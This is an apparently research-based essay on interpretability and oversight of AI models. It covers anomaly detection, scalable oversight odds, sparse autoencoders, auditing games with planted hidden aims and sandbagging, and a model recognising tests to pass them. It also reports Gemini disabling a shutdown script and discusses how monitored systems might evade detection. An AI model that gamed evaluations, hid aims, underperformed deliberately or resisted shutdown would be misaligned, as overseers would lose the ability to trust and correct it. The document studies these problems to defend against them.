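Suppose a model predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. It may do so because it predicts that a person will be standing there, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a deliberately simplified account of how to tell these cases apart, in which a single neuron is active whenever the model predicts a person in front of the camera.

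An algorithm explains the predicted faces in a set of trusted cases by tracing them back to this neuron. Later, the model predicts a face while the neuron is inactive. The old explanation doesn't account for this prediction, so the algorithm flags it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

Nobody has to know what the neuron represents, or even that it exists. The post argues that any successful interpretability method would have to find it, and that an explanation is easier to find when people don't have to understand it. The human overseer has to know that the trusted cases were normal and decide what to do when the alarm sounds. Some alarms will be false, because a model can also get a right answer in an unusual but harmless way.

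A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has described several obstacles, including the difficulty of deciding what needs explaining. A language model that reads "Barack" will probably continue with "Obama", and nothing inside the network explains why, since this is a fact about the text it learned from. But an algorithm that also treated "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact that needs no explanation would explain nothing that matters for safety.

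Another obstacle is that a search for explanations can go beyond what the model knows. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having connected the two. An algorithm that searched for the best explanation of the model's behaviour might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't know, before it found any deception by the model.

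The researcher also worried about explanations that appeal to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. Similarly, "a competent system wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture on the screen, but it explains it equally well whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now hopes to explain everything a network computes, and to accept plain facts only about the data. One simple example is that "Obama" follows "Barack". "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that favours simple facts wouldn't select it. The researcher also thought ARC no longer had to decide in advance which behaviour deserved the most effort, because one explanation would cover everything the model had learned. This plan is clearer than the previous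 one but, as the researcher conceded, more ambitious.

### What ARC has achieved so far

ARC has meanwhile set a goal that is easier to measure. It wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, at least as accurately as one could by running the network on random inputs with the same computing power. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a catastrophe.

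The Alignment Research Center illustrates the advantage with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Each condition has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for a catastrophe to appear would take about 10¹⁸.

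The main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how the averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

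A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to find. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to improve these methods, notes that they break down as networks get deeper and calls the goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard". Anomaly detection is further off. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC's work on it is mostly on hold.

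Even if all this worked, people would have to decide what counts as a catastrophe. In its 2025 plan, ARC suggests that a group of AI systems could investigate each output and classify it, but acknowledges that a smarter model could find ways to fool them.

### Who explains the explainer?

All these proposals rely on machines that people may not fully understand. Cheng argues that no arrangement of this kind can produce a full explanation. He considers three possibilities:

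- **A model explains itself.** Cheng says that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out, because a complex enough formal system can't fully describe itself from within.
- **A larger system explains the model.** Somebody then has to explain the larger system, and so on without end.
- **People and AI systems work together.** Cheng says that neither can fully explain itself, and that combining them doesn't remove this limit.

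The appeal to Gödel misstates his theorem. He proved that a consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic can't prove every true statement about arithmetic. That doesn't stop a system from containing a full description of itself, and programmers regularly write short programs that print their own code. Even if complete self-explanation were impossible, a model might still be able to explain why it recommended one accelerator design over another.

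The argument about teams doesn't work either, because a limit on what each member can say about itself doesn't limit what the members can say about one another. Two people can describe the backs of each other's heads even though neither can see their own.

The objection that explainers would form an endless chain is harder to dismiss. The chain would be endless if people had to understand each machine fully before relying on it, but they don't do this with other tools. Mathematicians trust Alpöge's proof because programs far simpler than the proof have checked it. The beginner trusts the outcome of the chess game because checkmate is easy to recognise. In both cases the chain ends with something simple enough for a person to check.

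Some plans need a trusted model to oversee a stronger one, which then oversees a model that is stronger still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often this would succeed in four games when the final system was 400 Elo points ahead. In chess, a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 1 point in 11 games. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about back doors in code and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

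These estimates come from a model of simplified games, but they suggest that the real difficulty is reliability. One machine could in principle check whether the next can be trusted, but every step can fail. A success rate of about one in two may be good enough for catching plagiarism if the overseer can try again, but it is far too low for approving a machine that could do irreversible harm.

An overseer who wants to trust the next machine in the chain needs to know whatever that machine knows that would make its advice misleading. This is much less than a full explanation of the machine, but a good track record alone isn't enough, because a deceptive machine could have an equally good one. Finding out what the machine knows is the original problem of oversight, and it recurs at every step in the chain.

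Christiano's answer is to keep the steps small. In an online discussion in 2022, he described a planner and a supervisor that are parts of the same network and learn from the same data. The supervisor improves as the planner does, and nobody needs a larger machine to explain either. The remaining difficulty is that the planner may use information that the supervisor doesn't report, even though it is in the network they share. He said his own research concentrated on this case.

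The other researcher in that discussion worried about what happens when a network works with tools, notes or other networks. Christiano agreed in principle that even a network with a pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network. Such a combination could try to disempower everyone even if the network contained no representation of that aim, so an overseer with a perfect explanation of the network would still have to read the notes.

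## What should interpretability research aim for?

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. The table lists four goals, starting with the one that requires the most understanding. The middle column concerns the superiority argument, which holds that anyone who understood everything a system knows would be its equal or superior.

| Goal | Does the superiority argument apply? | What would count as success |
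|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineer the whole network | Only if one person has to hold the entire explanation in mind | People can write a program that does the same job, without any training |
| Know every fact the model relies on | Partly: the overseer would know as much as the model but need not be as capable | Learning what the model believes would never give us a reason to overrule the overseer |
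| Find specific dangerous facts or aims | No | In blind tests, auditors nearly always find a planted aim and rarely raise false alarms |
| Add evidence to behavioural tests | No | Tests catch more problems with interpretability than without it |

### Rewriting a network as a readable program

In a public debate in 2023, an advocate of complete reverse engineering said the job would be finished when researchers knew a language model's algorithms well enough to write a comparable program in Python. He thought this was feasible because networks can handle data they weren't trained on. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, one for each weight in the language model GPT-3, could match its training text perfectly and still fail on a new sentence, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new sentences, so he concluded that the algorithm inside it has a much shorter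 description than its weights.

A sceptic in the debate replied that people might not be able to understand the short description. He also thought that writing a new system from scratch, with help from AI models, would be easier than decoding an existing one, just as a programmer may find it easier to rewrite confusing software than to repair it. The advocate pointed out that people had long tried to write language programs by hand, without much success. He said an AI system that could do it for them would have to be smarter than they are, and he didn't want to depend on one before anyone knew how to make it safe.

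Even complete reverse engineering wouldn't make researchers more capable than the model. Deep Blue outplayed its engineers at chess, even though they could have explained what every number in the program meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

The amount of detail is a more serious problem. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), but he accepts that it may be impossible, and a commenter on the post was sure that it is. Someone who could answer any question about an AI system would need to have all its detail in their head. Looking up the relevant detail for each question wouldn't help, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere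 in the network invalidates the answer. For example, an explanation of why a model recommends a drug could be wrong if a rarely active part of the network changes the recommendation for patients from one town.

Ruling this out requires checking the whole network. That is an enormous job, but it doesn't require a superhuman mind, because people could check one part at a time and machines could do most of the work.

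So far researchers have explained only small pieces of what networks do. A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together produce one behaviour. In 2022 researchers published a circuit that an early language model, GPT-2, uses to predict which of two people's names comes next in a sentence. That circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total, and leaves out another major type of component. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day. The team checks a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average values and testing whether the network still produces the behaviour.

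However, these circuits come from new networks that the team trained to be easy to interpret. Gao expects the methods to extend to existing models, but researchers can explain much less of those. One team that traced the steps inside a large language model in 2025 gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Another researcher estimated that no published explanation accounts for more than 20–50% of the small part of a model it addresses. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He suggests a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, as a realistic next step.

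One commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and throw away the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wasn't fully convinced. The understood part might consist of a huge number of small rules that each make sense, and nobody would know what they might do together.

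### Listing everything a model represents

An overseer who knows every fact a model relies on, like Christiano's universal overseer, can do without the algorithms that use them. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would provide a list of these facts, or at least of the concepts that make them up. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum,

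activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps most of the f's at zero, so only a few features describe any one moment. Ideally each feature stands for a single concept, such as "genres of music that express discontent".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so these features would be at most 3% of the total. A person who examined one feature a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 8,300 years to get through a billion. Anthropic therefore uses AI systems to work out what the features mean.

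A longer list might not be enough. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes that some features don't correspond to anything people can interpret or act on. The sum of the features also only approximates the activations, and in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team reports that the error is significant and shows no sign of disappearing. The team had expected classifiers built from a few features to be more reliable on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly weren't. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considered them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model can represent whether it knows any facts about a particular person.

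An overseer may not need the whole list. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that understanding AI systems down to the last neuron is neither likely nor desirable, but compares these systems to bridges. An engineer can check that a bridge is stable without tracking the vibrations of the crystals in its steel, because the crystals affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties, such as heat and strain. If deception is also a large-scale behaviour, and only a few such behaviours are active for each word a model writes, checking every word for deception could take little work. The post offers this as a plausible story, but gives none of its stories more than a 50% chance of being true.

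In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Nanda set a lower goal. He thinks that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would be a real help when combined with other techniques. How much it would help depends on which concepts the tools miss. If the misses were random, the tools would have an 81% chance of noticing each use of a concept, and they would miss a plan that used the concept ten times about once in 16 million attempts. But if the concept were among the 10% that the tools can't detect at all, they would miss the plan every time.

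### Looking for one dangerous aim

An auditor can look for a dangerous aim in a model without understanding the rest of it, just as a bank examiner can look for fraud without learning to run the bank. To test how well this works, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask others to find it without telling them what it is.

Amodei describes one such exercise at Anthropic, in which several teams found the flaw and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in what appears to be the same exercise, three of the four teams found the model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in how its trainers scored it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where the flaw was deliberate underperformance, several methods that look inside models showed promise only after the auditors had learned which models were underperforming.

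One exercise with four teams can't show which tools helped. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They chose 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a more effective method for half of them.

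The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a helper model to write many different fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Outside that format, a model sometimes reveals things that it would hide as an assistant.

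The five tools that look inside the model did worse. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from demonstrations, they made almost no difference. On models with the more effective training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One of the five tools pushed the model's activations in the direction of honesty. Models then often claimed to have faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

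Individual cases were more encouraging. One model gave sceptical answers about AI regulation only when someone brought up specific legislation. The agent detected this in 1 of 16 investigations without tools, in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle. Two tools that used only prompts did slightly better, with 15 of 16.

The agent often had the evidence and still failed to work out what the model was doing. In a model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent saw this, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and failed to guess that the model was writing the expected test answers straight into its programs. Someone who reads a model's activations still has to think of the right hypothesis. An overseer who asks a model narrow questions has the same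 difficulty, because even honest answers help only if the overseer thinks of the right questions.

These results may understate how useful interpretability is, since Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models and a better investigator might get more out of the same tools. They may also overstate it, because an aim planted by brief special training probably leaves clearer traces than one that develops gradually, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. The success rates also don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

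Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to catch a dangerous model than to confirm that a model is safe, because an auditor who finds nothing may have missed something. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and an audit catches 58% of those models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance that a model has a hidden aim from 10% to about 4.5%. An audit that caught 99% would lower it to about 0.1%.

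A deceptive model may also contain nothing distinctive to detect. The advocate of reverse engineering in the 2023 debate didn't expect to find a component dedicated to lying, because a model could deceive people with the same parts it uses to understand them. And cryptography shows that a network could in principle hide an aim so well that no practical method would find it. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes this but points out that training only produces networks that can be learned step by step, and there is no particular reason for those to look like ciphers. This is reassuring about accidents of training, but less so about a system that understands how people inspect it and has a reason to avoid detection.

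### What interpretability adds to ordinary tests

Work towards the least demanding goal has already had a practical success. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical option to pass them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Anthropic dealt with this. They compared the activations for two prompts to find a direction v associated with being tested, and subtracted it while the model worked:

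new activations = activations − k·v,

where k sets the strength of the change. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, and a single pair of prompts gave them a better direction than any sparse autoencoder did.

The model wouldn't necessarily misbehave 8% of the time in real use. Interfering with activations can have side effects, and interfering with them along several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it blackmail anyone, which is one of the behaviours the tests look for. But the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0% result, and behavioural tests alone might not have.

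Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its internals. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once the instructions stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

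A weak method can be worth adding if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of harmful actions and a probe misses 40%. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, using both leaves only 8% undetected. If the probe misses everything the tests miss, it adds nothing. Nanda recommends using probes as a first check, because they take very little compute to run, and following up with slower methods, such as having another model read the written reasoning, when a probe flags something.

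AuditBench suggests that this approach has a limit, because an extra source of evidence can distract an investigator who can't tell good leads from bad ones. Researchers therefore need to test each method in combination with the others.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Nanda's team once hoped to reverse engineer whole networks, but in late 2025 it announced that it was giving this up to work on problems where interpretability could help soon. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue that researchers should measure their work against concrete safety tasks.

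The team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, judging them largely by how accurately they reproduced a network's activations with a limited number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for safety. The team learned far more when it tried to use the features for tasks such as recognising harmful requests or finding a hidden goal. It now advises researchers to pick a task with a checkable result and to try the simplest methods first. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities in two to five years.

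Gao thinks partial methods will break as AI changes. He compares them to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the problem goes away. The fix may work, but a programmer who doesn't know why can't tell when it will fail. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what the software is doing at each step and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

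A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone can plan major discoveries around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods which look inside models take more resources than other methods but must beat them on the same tasks. It argues that researchers will therefore keep whatever improves the score, even if it explains nothing. Nanda's team can partly answer this, because some of its tasks test understanding. For instance, a researcher might have to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving its user.

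Another argument for the ambitious programme is that detecting deception may not be enough to remove it. If a company trains a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses. A supporter of Gao's position argued that people who understood why the deception arose could correct its cause without training against the detector, though nobody yet understands a large model well enough to do this.

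The evidence so far favours the pragmatists on current models. Gao's best circuits are in specially trained networks, while a direction derived from two prompts exposed a problem in a commercial model. But this is weak evidence about systems that may work quite differently ten years from now. The commenter who considered full understanding impossible still wanted some researchers to pursue Gao's agenda, because its methods seem more likely to work on such systems.

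Either programme could also make AI more capable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by listing improvements that interpretability research made possible, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better language-processing networks more recently. In the 2023 debate, both sides considered such improvements a risk. If researchers could rewrite a large model as readable code, other people could use that code to build a stronger model.

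### Should people build systems they only partly understand?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He would bet strongly that interpretability can become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced AI, but only in five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

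By these dates, the systems could arrive at least three years before the means to inspect them. Amodei wants to narrow the gap by speeding up research, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thinks export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. Even the full two years wouldn't close a three-year gap, but Amodei argues that every advance in interpretability improves the chances of a good outcome, even if the work is incomplete.

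Yudkowsky and Soares think people shouldn't build superhuman AI until they know far more about how to make it safe. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* guesses that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be. Its best example of progress is a 2024 demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small language model had ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that activations associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September were unusually strong. When they suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the work but remarked that the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He and Soares support interpretability research and once urged a foundation to spend a billion dollars on it, but they say that reading a system's thoughts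 wouldn't by itself let people change what it is trying to do.

Nanda shares much of their pessimism about superintelligence. He used to believe that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards, which he loosely defines as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will provide that reliability without a breakthrough. He thinks this leaves three options: not building superintelligence, relying on less advanced AI systems to find better methods, or accepting the risk of building it without such safeguards.

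Even a 99.9% success rate may not be enough if people have to succeed repeatedly. With 100 dangerous systems and an independent 0.1% chance of failure for each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5%. This is a strong argument for waiting when a single failure could be irreversible. It requires only the narrower claim that people can't reliably find the facts that would make a system dangerous, so it doesn't depend on the superiority argument. Incomplete understanding alone isn't a reason to wait, since people use plenty of things they don't fully understand, including metformin.

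Those who would go ahead with partial understanding have two main replies. First, Nanda argues that systems short of superintelligence will be much easier to test and control, so imperfect safeguards could prevent a lot of harm and might let people use these systems for safety research. Opponents can answer that nobody will know exactly when a system has become too capable for the safeguards. The second reply is that if one country waits, another may not. Amodei expects competition to make any slowdown impossible if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time. Such competition wouldn't make an unsafe system safer to build, but it is a reason for the two countries to seek an agreement.

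One defender of partial safeguards compared them to extra pieces in chess. A person can beat a much stronger program if the program starts without its queen, so people might beat a superintelligence if they have a large enough advantage. Others pointed out that most chess programs have never learned to play without a queen. A version of the program Leela trained for this handicap reportedly plays at a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time each side has, which is enough to beat most people. A system that knows how people monitor it could likewise learn to work around the monitoring, and nobody knows how large an advantage would be enough.

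The two camps could still agree in advance on what an audit must achieve before anyone builds a more powerful system. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.
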